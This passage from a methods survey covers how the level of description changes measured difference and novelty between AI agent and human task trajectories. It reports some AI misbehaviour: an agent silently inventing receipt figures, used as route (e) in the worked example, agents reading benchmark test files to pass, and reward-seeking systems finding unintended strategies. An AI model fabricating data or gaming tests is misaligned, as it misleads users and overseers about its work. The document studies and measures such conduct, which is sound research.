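# Choosing the level of abstraction at which AI agent and human trajectories are compared

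## What is being compared, and why the description matters

Comparing agent and human trajectories means judging how similar the record of an AI system carrying out a task is to records of people carrying out the same task. The result depends heavily on how the records are described. Hardly any two workers press the same keys in the same order, even with the same instructions and software, but a one-sentence summary would be much the same for nearly everyone who finished the task. Anyone who wants to report that an agent works as people do, or in a way no person has, must choose a level of description between these extremes.

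### Agents, scaffolds and trajectories

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It cannot open a file or click a button, but it can produce a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that requests an action, such as running a command or reading a file. Other software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as new text, and the model then produces its next call.

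The scaffold is the software surrounding the model. It gives the model its tools, its instructions, a memory of earlier steps and the loop in which it acts. The term is not used consistently. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory and calls the loop a "harness", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms for the whole. The wider sense suits comparisons of behaviour better, because the same model can act quite differently with different tools or instructions. An AI agent is the model and the scaffold together, so any finding about how an agent works applies to that combination.

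A trajectory is the ordered record of what a solver did and saw while working on one task. For coding agents, *SERA* (2026) lists the contents as actions, the resulting observations, and the model's written reasoning. The trajectory is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

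In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three professionals for each of 16 work tasks and recorded their mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. The agents that attempted the same tasks also clicked, scrolled and typed, but their logs include other kinds of entry, such as running a command, creating a file with given content, searching the web and thinking. One such entry can hold a whole file, so the agent and human logs differ greatly in grain. The agent logs also include written reasons, which may not match what the agent then does, while the human logs don't record why a person paused over a cell.

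Even a "raw" record can be an interpretation. Wang and colleagues could see only what the interface displayed for two commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and they inferred the actions from the agents' written thoughts.

Companies also want recordings of people for training. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, arguing that its agents needed real examples of how people use computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) describes the petition that followed and the exemptions Meta then offered. In late June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company would pause the programme.

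### Why anyone compares the two

Very different conduct can produce the same good result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and persuading, the other by making threats. A test that scores only the discount would rate them equally. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, and they respond by studying how each party reached the result.

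Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earns reward, and the reward rarely captures everything its designers want. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the observation that such systems can earn high reward through new strategies that nobody intended. Human practice then seems a useful boundary, because people have already tried what falls within it and mostly know how it turns out.

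Developers already try to keep AI systems close to human behaviour during training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method, a penalty that grows as the system favours actions that a base model, trained only to predict text, would rarely produce. The aim is to avoid the worst strategies, even if the system also misses some of the best. But the base model only imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues prove that a system kept close to it can still do things people would not. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator cannot rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions no person would take, and a capable learner can exploit this. Staying close to the base model therefore does not establish that a system behaves like people, which is a reason to look at what the agents did.

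Some departures are useful. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, found a loophole in the stated policy. It failed the test as written but found a better solution for the customer. Many more departures are harmless. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions one user who clicks a Save button and another who presses Ctrl+S.

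Other departures from the expected route are more worrying. *AgentSpy* (2026) had assessors inspect records of tasks that agents had passed on all three attempts. In six tasks, all run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had read the benchmark's test files, in one case before writing its solution. This is an evaluation shortcut, a way of scoring well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. The pass marks did not show that this had happened. The assessors also flagged agents that had ignored the guidance files supplied with a task and solved it another way, which may not be a fault. A count of departures would treat these two behaviours alike.

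### One task, five routes

A small invented task makes the problem easier to see. Someone has photographs of five receipts and wants the figures from them in a spreadsheet. There are five routes to a finished file:

- (a) read each receipt and type the figures into Excel;
- (b) read each receipt and type the figures into an online sheet;
- (c) write a script that recognises the text in the photographs and fills the sheet, then check the rows against the images;
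- (d) write and run the same script, without the check;
- (e) write a script that fills the sheet with invented figures.

Route (e) is based on a real case. Wang and colleagues watched agents struggle to extract data from images of bills, a task the human workers in the study found trivial. One agent made up plausible numbers, put them in an Excel file and did not mention this anywhere in its written reasoning.

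The table describes each route in four ways.

| Route | Raw events (abridged) | Tool that fills the sheet | Source of the figures | One-line plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | open image, click cell in Excel, type digits | Excel | receipts | put the figures from five receipts in a spreadsheet |
| (b) | open image, click cell in browser, type digits | online sheet | receipts | the same |
| (c) | write script, run it, open images, compare rows | script | receipts | the same |
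| (d) | write script, run it | script | receipts | the same |
| (e) | write script containing made-up numbers, run it | script | invented | the same |

Comparing raw events distinguishes all five routes. It would also distinguish two people who both took route (a) if one of them mistyped a digit or opened the receipts in a different order.

Describing the routes by tool groups (c), (d) and (e) together, even though the script in (e) fabricates figures and the other two don't. It also separates Excel from the online sheet, a difference that hardly anyone who receives the figures would care about. Describing the routes by the source of the figures separates (e) from the other four, but it groups those four together and so hides the check in (c).

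All five are the same under the one-line plan, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that invented every number from a careful clerk. This risk exists in real data. In the workflows that Wang and colleagues produced with a language model, a step could be labeled "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed" while the agent was making up five entries.

A log of raw events is the most detailed description and keeps every difference, but it doesn't show which differences matter. The logs for (d) and (e) both show an agent writing a file and running it, and may differ by only a few lines of code. The log for (a) is a long run of clicks and key presses. A measure that counts differing events will therefore tend to place the invented figures close to the unchecked script, and both far from the typist.

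Which distinctions matter depends on who is making the comparison. A company that sells spreadsheet software has good reason to separate (a) from (b). An auditor wants to separate (e) from everything else, and probably (c) from (d), since an unchecked script can read a 7 as a 1 without anyone noticing. The columns could also have been defined differently. For example, a tool description that named the software libraries in each script would separate (e) from (c) and (d), because a script that invents numbers doesn't need a text-recognition library.

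### Abstraction maps and reference sets

Each of the last three columns is an abstraction map: a rule that replaces each trajectory by a shorter description, so that trajectories with the same description count as the same. The vocabulary for ordering such maps comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, where researchers group the states of an environment. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one grouping is finer than another if all states that are equivalent under it are also equivalent under the other. Carried over to trajectories, a map $\phi_1$ is finer than $\phi_2$ when, for every pair of trajectories $t$ and $t'$,

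$$\phi_1(t)=\phi_1(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_2(t)=\phi_2(t').$$

The map $\phi_2$ is then coarser, because it merges groups that $\phi_1$ keeps apart and splits none. The finest map leaves every trajectory unchanged, and the coarsest gives them all the same description. In the receipts task, the raw events are the finest description and the one-line plan is the coarsest.

Neither the tool map nor the source map is finer than the other. The tool map separates (a) from (b) but merges (d) with (e), and the source map does the reverse. Switching between them therefore changes which information is kept, not just how much detail there is. This makes talk of choosing a "level" slightly misleading, because the available maps can't all be ordered from coarse to fine.

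Some descriptions can be ordered from fine to coarse. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) does this for three descriptions of a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions. The finest uses the system's internal parameters, a coarser one uses the actions it tends to take, and the coarsest uses the effects of those actions. Different parameters can produce the same actions, and different actions can have the same effect. In an example from Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, a screen reader user presses Tab six times and a sighted user moves the mouse, and both reach the same button.

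A map can discard information from a log but cannot add any. If the recorder had stored the name of each script and not its contents, (d) and (e) could have left identical logs, and no later analysis could tell them apart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim of abstraction as making a problem smaller without changing anything important. In reinforcement learning, reward helps determine what is important, but office recordings come with nothing comparable, so someone has to decide what to keep.

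The same question arises in formal work on safety. Under a detailed enough description, every moment is unprecedented, so a rule against doing anything new would forbid everything. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore measure a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest computable rule that scans the history and stops exactly at that moment. They guarantee that the agent will not trigger a kind of event before a trusted mentor has, but only for events that a short rule can pick out.

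The level of abstraction can greatly change how similar an agent's behaviour appears to people's. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared an agent with eight sighted people on 30 desktop tasks, scoring the similarity of recurring patterns of behaviour from 0 to 100. When they described the recordings as mouse and keyboard operations, the agent's similarity to the people was 42.8, while the people's similarity to one another was 86.2. When they described the same recordings as methods, with labels such as "open" or "edit", the figures were 73.5 and 76.8, so the gap shrank from about 43 points to about 3.

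Changing the description can even reverse which pair looks more alike. On 84 tasks in a text terminal, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that the agent resembles people more than people resemble one another when the comparison uses exact keys (similarity of 34.07 versus 28.57). When keys are sorted into classes, people resemble one another more (62.73 versus 60.08). The margins are small, and the two comparisons also use different formulas for similarity, so the description may not explain the whole reversal.

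Claims of novelty also depend on the reference set, which is the collection of human trajectories or solutions that an agent's are compared with. *When AI Designs AI* (2026), for example, measures how far each machine-learning method designed by an agent lies from the nearest method in a collection of human ones. "New" in such a study means absent from the collection. With three workers per task, as in Wang and colleagues, a route that one professional in ten would take has a 73 percent chance of not appearing, so an agent that took it could look original only because so few people were sampled.

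### Five ways to choose

Researchers have defended five main approaches to choosing a map. Some apply fixed rules to the recorded actions, so that the same log always yields the same description. Others divide trajectories into workflow steps, which are stretches of consecutive actions that serve one sub-goal, and compare the purposes of those steps. Researchers interested mainly in originality often ignore the order of work and compare solution ideas, meaning the methods that finished solutions use, regardless of wording or layout. A fourth group merges two trajectories only if the difference between them has no consequences that matter for the purpose at hand. Others, including Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, describe every trajectory at several linked levels instead of choosing one map, to find out at which levels agents and people differ.

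## How a coarser description changes measured difference and novelty

The choice of description affects measured difference and novelty, partly for arithmetic reasons that have little to do with how anyone behaved. On the most common measures, a coarser description can lower an agent's novelty and its difference from people or leave them unchanged, but it can never raise them. Finding that an agent looks more human under a coarser description is therefore weak evidence on its own, because on those measures it could not have looked less human.

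### Distance, divergence and novel share

Suppose an agent attempts a task many times, and many people do the same task. An abstraction map sorts all the trajectories into groups. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of the agent's trajectories in group $i$, and $q_i$ the fraction of the people's. These fractions form two probability distributions, $P$ for the agent and $Q$ for people.

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two and halves the result:

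$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

The total variation distance is 0 when the agent uses each description as often as people do, and 1 when they have no description in common. It also equals the largest gap between agent and people in the probability of any one set of descriptions. The factor of one half in its formula is a convention. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, leave it out, so their distance runs up to 2, and they note that both versions are common.

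Kullback-Leibler divergence works with ratios:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

For each agent trajectory, this takes the logarithm of how many times more often its description occurs among the agent's trajectories than among people's, then averages the results. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number. The divergence is infinite if the agent does anything that no person does, which makes it awkward for studying novelty, because it has the same value whether one run in a thousand is unprecedented or all of them are. Many studies instead use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite.

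The novel share is the fraction of the agent's trajectories whose description matches nothing in the reference set:

$$N=\sum_{i\,:\,q_i=0}p_i.$$

Here $q_i=0$ means that no human recording in the set has description $i$. A single matching recording makes a description familiar, however rarely people use it.

### Why merging groups can only lower them

Take two groups, 1 and 2, and merge them. Before the merge they contribute $|p_1-q_1|+|p_2-q_2|$ to the sum in the total variation distance. The merged group holds a fraction $p_1+p_2$ of the agent's trajectories and $q_1+q_2$ of the people's, so it contributes

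$$|(p_1-q_1)+(p_2-q_2)|\;\le\;|p_1-q_1|+|p_2-q_2|.$$

Merging groups cannot increase the distance, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and the other groups don't change. A coarser map is the result of many such merges.

The two sides are equal when the agent uses both groups more often than people do, or both less often. If it uses one group more often and the other less often, the differences partly cancel and the distance falls.

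Moving to a coarser description can make a novel trajectory familiar but never the reverse, so the novel share can't rise. Let $\phi_1$ be the finer map and $\phi_2$ the coarser one. If an agent's trajectory $t$ is not novel under $\phi_1$, some human recording $h$ has the same description, so $\phi_1(t)=\phi_1(h)$. By the definition of a coarser map, $\phi_2(t)=\phi_2(h)$ as well, so $t$ is not novel under $\phi_2$ either.

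The general result is the data processing inequality. Writing $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ for the distributions of descriptions under a map $\phi$, it reads

$$D(P_{\phi_2}\|Q_{\phi_2})\le D(P_{\phi_1}\|Q_{\phi_1}).$$

van Erven and Harremoës prove this for a whole family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which differ in a parameter called the order. Order 1 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Order 0, taken from people to the agent, works out as $-\ln(1-N)$, so the novel share belongs to the same family. The inequality also holds for a map that assigns labels partly at random, provided the same random rule applies to agents and people.

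*On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences* (2009) covers another wide class of divergences, including total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It proves that no finite grouping can raise the divergence between two distributions above its ungrouped value, though some finite groupings come as close to that value as one likes.

### The receipts task in numbers

In the example of the five photographed receipts, suppose that 50 percent of people type into Excel (route a), 30 percent type into an online sheet (route b), and 20 percent use the checked script (route c). The agent uses the checked script in 30 percent of its runs, the unchecked script (route d) in 40 percent, and the script with invented figures (route e) in 30 percent.

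| Description | People | Agent | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler, agent from people | Novel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events | all distinct | all distinct | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Route (a, b, c, d, e) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 | infinite | 0.7 |
| Tool (typing, script) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Source of figures (read, invented) | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 | infinite | 0.3 |
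| One-line plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the routes, the five differences are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. They add up to 1.6, and half of that is 0.8. The novel share is 0.7 because no person takes (d) or (e).

The tool description here groups Excel and the online sheet together as "typing". Going from five routes to two tools leaves the distance at 0.8, because people use both typing routes more than the agent does and the agent uses all three script routes more than people do, so no differences cancel when the routes are merged. But the novel share drops from 0.7 to 0. Some careful people also wrote scripts, so under this description everything the agent did has a human precedent, even though it fabricates figures in three runs out of ten.

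Describing the runs by the source of the figures has the opposite effect. The typists and the honest scripts fall into one group, so the distance falls to 0.3. The fabricated runs stay in a group of their own, so the novel share is 0.3.

Each of these two maps is coarser than the route map and finer than the one-line plan. Measured difference and novelty fall from the route map to the plan, whichever of the two maps comes between them, as they must. Neither map is finer than the other, so the theorem doesn't determine which gives higher values. The agent looks more different from people under the tool map but more novel under the source map. Both maps have two groups, so whether the invented figures show up depends only on the choice of features.

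Keeping both features gives three groups: typing from the receipts, using a script that reads them, and using a script that invents figures. The distance is then 0.8 and the novel share is 0.3. Combining features can never give a lower score than using either one alone, and it can give a much higher one, because familiar parts can form a new combination. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives an example. After the training text "alligators resemble crocodiles, and dolphins resemble sharks", the sentence "alligators resemble sharks" is new as a run of three words, although both of its word pairs have occurred before. Similarly, an agent may combine steps that all have precedents in a way that nobody in the reference set did.

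Bisimulation merges only what is equivalent for planning (Rosas, 2026, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*). It could guide the choice of abstraction level only if the task came with a reward.

The choice of features matters just as much in real recordings. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for 43 hours and labelled what people were doing with six activities, such as using a computer or having a meal. They compared five regular occupants with simulated versions of them. Two of the six simulators used statistics of each person's recorded activities, and the other four relied on a language model's choices.

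The statistical simulators were far closer than the others to the real people in the share of the day spent on each activity, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.01 against 0.19 to 0.24. But they were the furthest away in the number of times a day that a person switched activity. Real days had about 27 switches on average. The statistical simulators produced 32 to 38 too many, while the others produced 11 to 15 too few. As in the receipts example, each description discards what the other measures. With only five people, the exact figures may not carry over to another office, but the disagreement between the two descriptions is large.

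In the same study, divergence fell on all 13 distributional measures when Cheng and colleagues averaged the five people into one distribution before comparing, instead of comparing each person with the matching simulation. This averaging is a merge that discards whose day it was, so the theorem would lead one to expect the fall, and a simulator can produce a realistic average day while getting each individual wrong.

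### Why the comparison needs a human-human baseline

In raw events, the agent has a novel share of 1, the highest possible, but this is less striking when compared with what a person would score.

Suppose a researcher has recorded ten people and wants to know how much of human practice the recordings miss. Ecologists face the same question when they have caught some animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The usual answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed in wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. As *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) puts it for microbes, the share of the community that belongs to unseen species is about the share of the sample that belongs to species seen exactly once. With $f_1$ descriptions that occur once among $n$ recordings, the estimate is

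$$\widehat{M}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The estimate is reasonable because it equals the result of comparing each of the ten recordings with the other nine. A recording's description is missing from the other nine exactly when it was seen only once, so $f_1$ of the ten recordings have no match. The estimate is therefore the novel share of a person, measured against the other people in the sample.

The estimate is slightly too high on average because each comparison uses nine people instead of ten. If description $i$ has probability $q_i$ among people, the estimate averages $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{9}$, while the quantity we want averages $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{10}$. The gap is never more than one tenth. With $n$ people, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes.

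For raw events, all ten recordings differ, so $f_1=10$ and the estimate is 1. An eleventh person would almost certainly produce a new log too and also score 1, so we learn nothing about the agent from its score of 1.

For routes, suppose the ten people divide as in the example, with five on (a), three on (b) and two on (c). No route occurs only once, so the estimate is 0. We would expect an eleventh person to take one of these three routes, so the agent's 0.7 is far above what we would expect from another person.

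Merging groups can only reduce the number of descriptions that occur once, so the novel shares of both people and the agent fall as maps get coarser. The difference between the two shares does not always fall, however. It is 0 for raw events, 0.7 for routes, 0.3 for the source of the figures and 0 for the one-line plan. An agent's novelty beyond that of people can therefore be greatest at an intermediate level of detail, even though its own novel share is greatest in the raw log. This is the main reason to compare people with one another under every description used for the agent.

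*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ecological methods to business event logs, where the abstraction determines what counts as a species. In its example of nine events, two activities occur only once. When the same log is described as pairs of successive activities, six pairs occur only once, so the plain estimate of unseen behaviour rises from 2 in 9 to 6 in 8. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents software that estimates a log's completeness under several descriptions, from single activities to whole traces.

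An estimate of 0 from ten people needs some caution. Imenkamp and colleagues warn that a small sample may happen to contain nothing that occurs exactly once, and will then look complete when it isn't. One person's oversight could also remove most of the finding. If one of the two people on route (c) had forgotten to check the output, and so taken route (d), the counts would be 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the human estimate would rise to 0.2. Route (d) would then have a precedent, so the agent's novel share would drop to 0.3, and its excess over people would fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

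This is a known weakness of the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts its worst-case mean squared error at a little over $0.6/n$, which implies a typical error of about 0.25 for ten recordings. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a correction that pulls unreliable estimates towards one half. In its example, a language model's 15 answers to one question fall into six groups by meaning, three of which contain a single answer. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, and the correction raises it to 0.204, slightly closer to the 0.21 built into the example. The correction cannot help with the routes, because it leaves an estimate of exactly 0 unchanged. The remedy there is to record more people.

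Measures of distance need a baseline for similar reasons. Two finite samples from the same source rarely have identical proportions, so some distance appears even when behaviour does not differ. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared separate sets of 25 trajectories from the same AI agent. The median Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.060 to 0.069 between these sets and 0.149 to 0.244 between different agents. A reader who saw only the second range would overestimate how much of the distance reflects differences between the agents.

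In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) compared the system of the same name, which simulates how people use desktop software, with three simpler agents on 43 Windows tasks. They used 339 recordings of people who had succeeded at the tasks. For each task, they divided the average distance between agent and human action sequences by the average distance between one human's sequence and another's. The four agents scored between 1.89 and 2.20, so all of them were roughly twice as far from people as people were from one another.

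The division also changed which agent was closest to people. Before it, COGENT was closest, at 0.511, ahead of an agent that chose each action by majority vote among five proposals, at 0.532. Afterwards the voting agent was closest, at 1.89, compared with 2.02 for COGENT. Neither difference is statistically significant. The order can change because dividing gives more weight to tasks on which people behave alike, where even a small departure from their behavior is relatively large.

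Dividing by the human-human distance doesn't work when people agree completely. In the receipts task, everyone read their figures from the receipts, so the human-human distance by source is 0. Chi and colleagues add a millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would give the agent a score of 300,000. Subtracting the human-human distance would give 0.3, which is easier to interpret. Complete agreement will be common with coarse descriptions, so subtraction is often the safer comparison.

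### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns measures that depend only on whether two descriptions are the same and how often each occurs. Many studies of trajectories instead measure how far apart two sequences are, usually with edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Longer sequences can differ in more places, so researchers often divide the distance by length.

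If a map replaces each action with a broader label, one for one, the edit distance cannot rise. Any edits that turn one original sequence into the other also work on the labels, and the lengths stay the same, so the normalised distance cannot rise either. But the normalised distance can rise when a map shortens the sequences. Suppose one solver opens a file, presses eight keys and saves, while another opens the file, presses the same keys and prints. The sequences differ in one action out of ten, a normalised distance of 0.1. If a coarser map describes each run of key presses as a single "type" action, the sequences become "open, type, save" and "open, type, print". They now differ in one action out of three, a normalised distance of 0.33.

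*Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (2015) points out the same effect in documents, where a small difference counts for more between short texts than between long ones. Leaving out the division by length doesn't entirely solve the problem. If one person types, clicks once and types again while another types throughout, their sequences may differ by a single substitution. Once each run of typing is merged into one action, the sequences become "type, click, type" and "type", which are two deletions apart.

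Simple division by length can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. An agent's distance to one person could then exceed its distance to a second person plus the distance between the two people. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proves that a different way of normalising obeys the rule when all edits count equally. In the file example, however, that version gives the same 0.1 and 0.33, so it does not restore the guarantee about coarser maps.

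Embedding distances lack this guarantee too. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content lie close together. Two long scripts, one that reads the receipts and one that invents figures, might share nearly all their lines and so lie close together. Summaries that say only "read the figures" and "made up the figures" could well lie further apart. Although the summaries contain less information, the model computes their distance from new text, so it need not be smaller than the distance between the scripts. The only guarantee is that trajectories with identical descriptions under the finer map also have identical descriptions under the coarser one. An increase in distance may be useful if the summary has removed shared boilerplate and kept the difference that matters. But a rise or fall in embedding distance cannot by itself show which description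 is more detailed.

A coarser description can reverse the ranking of solvers even where the theorem applies in full. The theorem limits how each solver's own scores can change, but one solver's scores may fall much further than another's. For example, a second agent that always takes route (d), the unchecked script, has a distance and a novel share of 1 when compared by route, so it looks less human than the first agent, which has 0.8 and 0.7. By source of figures, which is a coarser map, the second agent scores 0 on both measures and the first scores 0.3, so the first now looks less human even though neither agent's scores rose.

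Studies of text show such crossings in real data. They count the runs of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces that never occur in a model's training data. Longer runs are a finer description, because two runs that match on five words also match on the first four. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* found model-written text less novel than human text for short runs and more novel for long ones. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found the reverse, with model-written text slightly more novel for runs of up to four and less novel for longer ones. It suggests that differences in the scale of models and data may explain the disagreement.

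The later study's result also depended on its human baseline. The first baseline was human text held back from the same collection as the training data. That text shared long passages with the training data, so the generated text looked more novel at every length. The generated text proved less novel for long runs only when it was compared with documents written after the collection's cut-off date. Recordings of people can mislead in the same way. For example, if several people followed one tutorial that also served as the reference, their recordings would make ordinary human practice look more uniform than it is.

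## The case for comparing recorded actions by fixed rules

The most direct way to choose a description is to write the rules before looking at any runs and have a program apply them to every log. One rule might label any command that opens a file as "file read". Another might count the labels two runs have in common.

The main argument for this approach is that other people can check it. Anyone with the logs and the code gets the same labels, and anyone who doubts a label can look up the log entry and the rule behind it. A judge model's labels are harder to check because they may change with the prompt or when the provider updates the model. If the rules were written before the results were known, they are also harder to adjust to get a preferred result.

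The log also keeps evidence missing from summaries. In the receipts task, the one-line plan is the same for the agent that checked its rows against the images and the one that didn't. A rule that looks for images opened after the script ran distinguishes them. A failed command also stays in the log, whatever the agent later writes about its work.

### How TraceProbe compares two runs

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, a system that compares coding agents' recorded actions by fixed rules. In its opening example, two agents fix the same bug in a Python testing tool. The scaffold Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, took 10 steps without a failed action. The scaffold OpenCode, running the model GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered. Both fixes passed the tests.

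Every scaffold writes its log in its own format, so TraceProbe translates each log into a common list of steps. It then gives each step one of nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, reason, or starting a sub-agent. It also stores the action's target, such as a file or a search query. File names are relative to the project folder, so the same file matches across different working directories.

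Each action also gets an effect label, which records what became of it. A file write is "survived" if it lasts to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaces it. Reading a relevant file or running a validation command such as a test is "justified", while a successful read or search elsewhere is "off-anchor". For benchmark tasks, the relevant files are those the benchmark's reference solution changes. Other labels cover failed actions, actions such as planning that do not change files, and pure reasoning.

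TraceProbe compares two runs by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two actions match only if their types, targets and effect labels are compatible. Suppose a successful run searches for an error message, reads `parser.py`, edits it and runs the tests. A second run makes the same search, reads `config.py`, reads `parser.py`, edits it twice and runs the tests. Four actions match, which leaves the read of `config.py` and the first edit unmatched. The second edit overwrote the first, so the first is labelled "reverted" and doesn't match the edit in the successful run.

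Each unbroken stretch of unmatched or reordered actions is a divergence span. Here there are two, each one action long. Further rules name some spans. The double edit is a "rapid rewrite", meaning the agent overwrote a file within three steps of writing it and the other run did not. TraceProbe also grades the runs' agreement as strong, moderate or weak on file selection, edit stability and completion behaviour, which covers dead ends and inefficient ordering.

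The system can optionally use GPT-5.4 to label steps more finely, but Shu and colleagues keep those labels out of their main claims.

### Failed runs against successful ones

Shu and colleagues applied these rules to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests that check whether a change resolves it. They ran each problem once in each of five settings, for a total of 2,500 runs. The settings were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with each of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. All the solvers were agents, so the study tests the method but provides no direct evidence of how closely agents resemble people.

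When one setting resolved a task and another did not, they aligned the failed run with the successful one. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons in which the failed run departed from the successful one.

| Settings | Held fixed | Comparisons | File selection | Edit stability | Completion | Function selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | model | 52 | 38.5 | 15.4 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
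| Codex and OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | model | 101 | 95.0 | 37.6 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | scaffold | 92 | 71.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 17.0 |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 | scaffold | 73 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 20.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 | scaffold | 101 | 79.2 | 43.6 | 51.5 | 19.2 |

The second row seems to contradict the result that a coarser description cannot raise measured difference. Files look like a coarser description than functions, since each function is part of a file. Two runs that touch the same functions must therefore touch the same files, yet the runs differ on files in 95.0 percent of comparisons and on functions in only 42.6 percent.

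The two columns are consistent because they record different features. File selection covers every file that the agent searched, read or wrote. Function selection covers only the functions that the reference solution changes, and compares which of them the failed and successful runs reached. A failed run that opens a dozen irrelevant files and then makes a bad edit in the right function differs from the successful run on files but matches it on functions. The function description leaves out the irrelevant files, so it isn't a finer version of the file description.

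The percentages also have different denominators. The file figure covers all 101 comparisons, while the function figure leaves out those in which the rules could not identify a function. Both figures are grades that depend on thresholds, whereas the monotonicity result concerns whether descriptions are identical. The Opus 4.6 pair in the first row shows the opposite pattern, with a higher percentage on functions (52.4) than on files (38.5).

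Shu and colleagues conclude that file choice is too coarse to separate success from failure. For the GPT-5.4 pair, Codex and OpenCode, the measure seems to register a difference in nearly every comparison. File selection diverged in 93.0 percent of comparisons overall, so the 95.0 percent among failed runs is hardly a sign of failure. For the Opus 4.6 pair, it diverged in 18.6 percent of comparisons overall and 38.5 percent among failed runs, which is a real increase.

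Keeping the rules fixed also let the study check whether its findings held on new data. One rule flags a "search loop" when an agent makes at least ten searches or file reads in a row without writing a file or running a validation command. Such loops occurred in 56.1 percent of failed runs and 41.1 percent of successful ones. They also became more common with difficulty, from 34.2 percent of runs on easy tasks to 67.6 percent on hard ones, so part of their link with failure may reflect task difficulty. When Shu and colleagues applied the unchanged rules to 266 tasks from a harder benchmark, search loops were still more common in failed runs. Another pattern, in which an agent keeps reading and rewriting one file without success, had been more common in failed runs but was now more common in successful ones. Adjusting the rules to the new data might have hidden that reversal.

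A fixed rule can apply the same wrong label every time. TraceProbe registered a passing validation command in only 1.4 to 4.4 percent of tasks, depending on the setting, although the agents resolved 64 to 78 percent of the tasks. Perhaps the agents could rarely get the projects' tests to run, or perhaps the rule misses most passes. An auditor can at least check the logs to find out why the figure is so low.

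### Four simpler distances

Aligning runs is complicated. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with four measures that can each be written in one line. Let $x$ and $y$ be the action sequences of two solvers on the same task.

The first measure ignores order and compares how often each type of action occurs. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two frequency distributions and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

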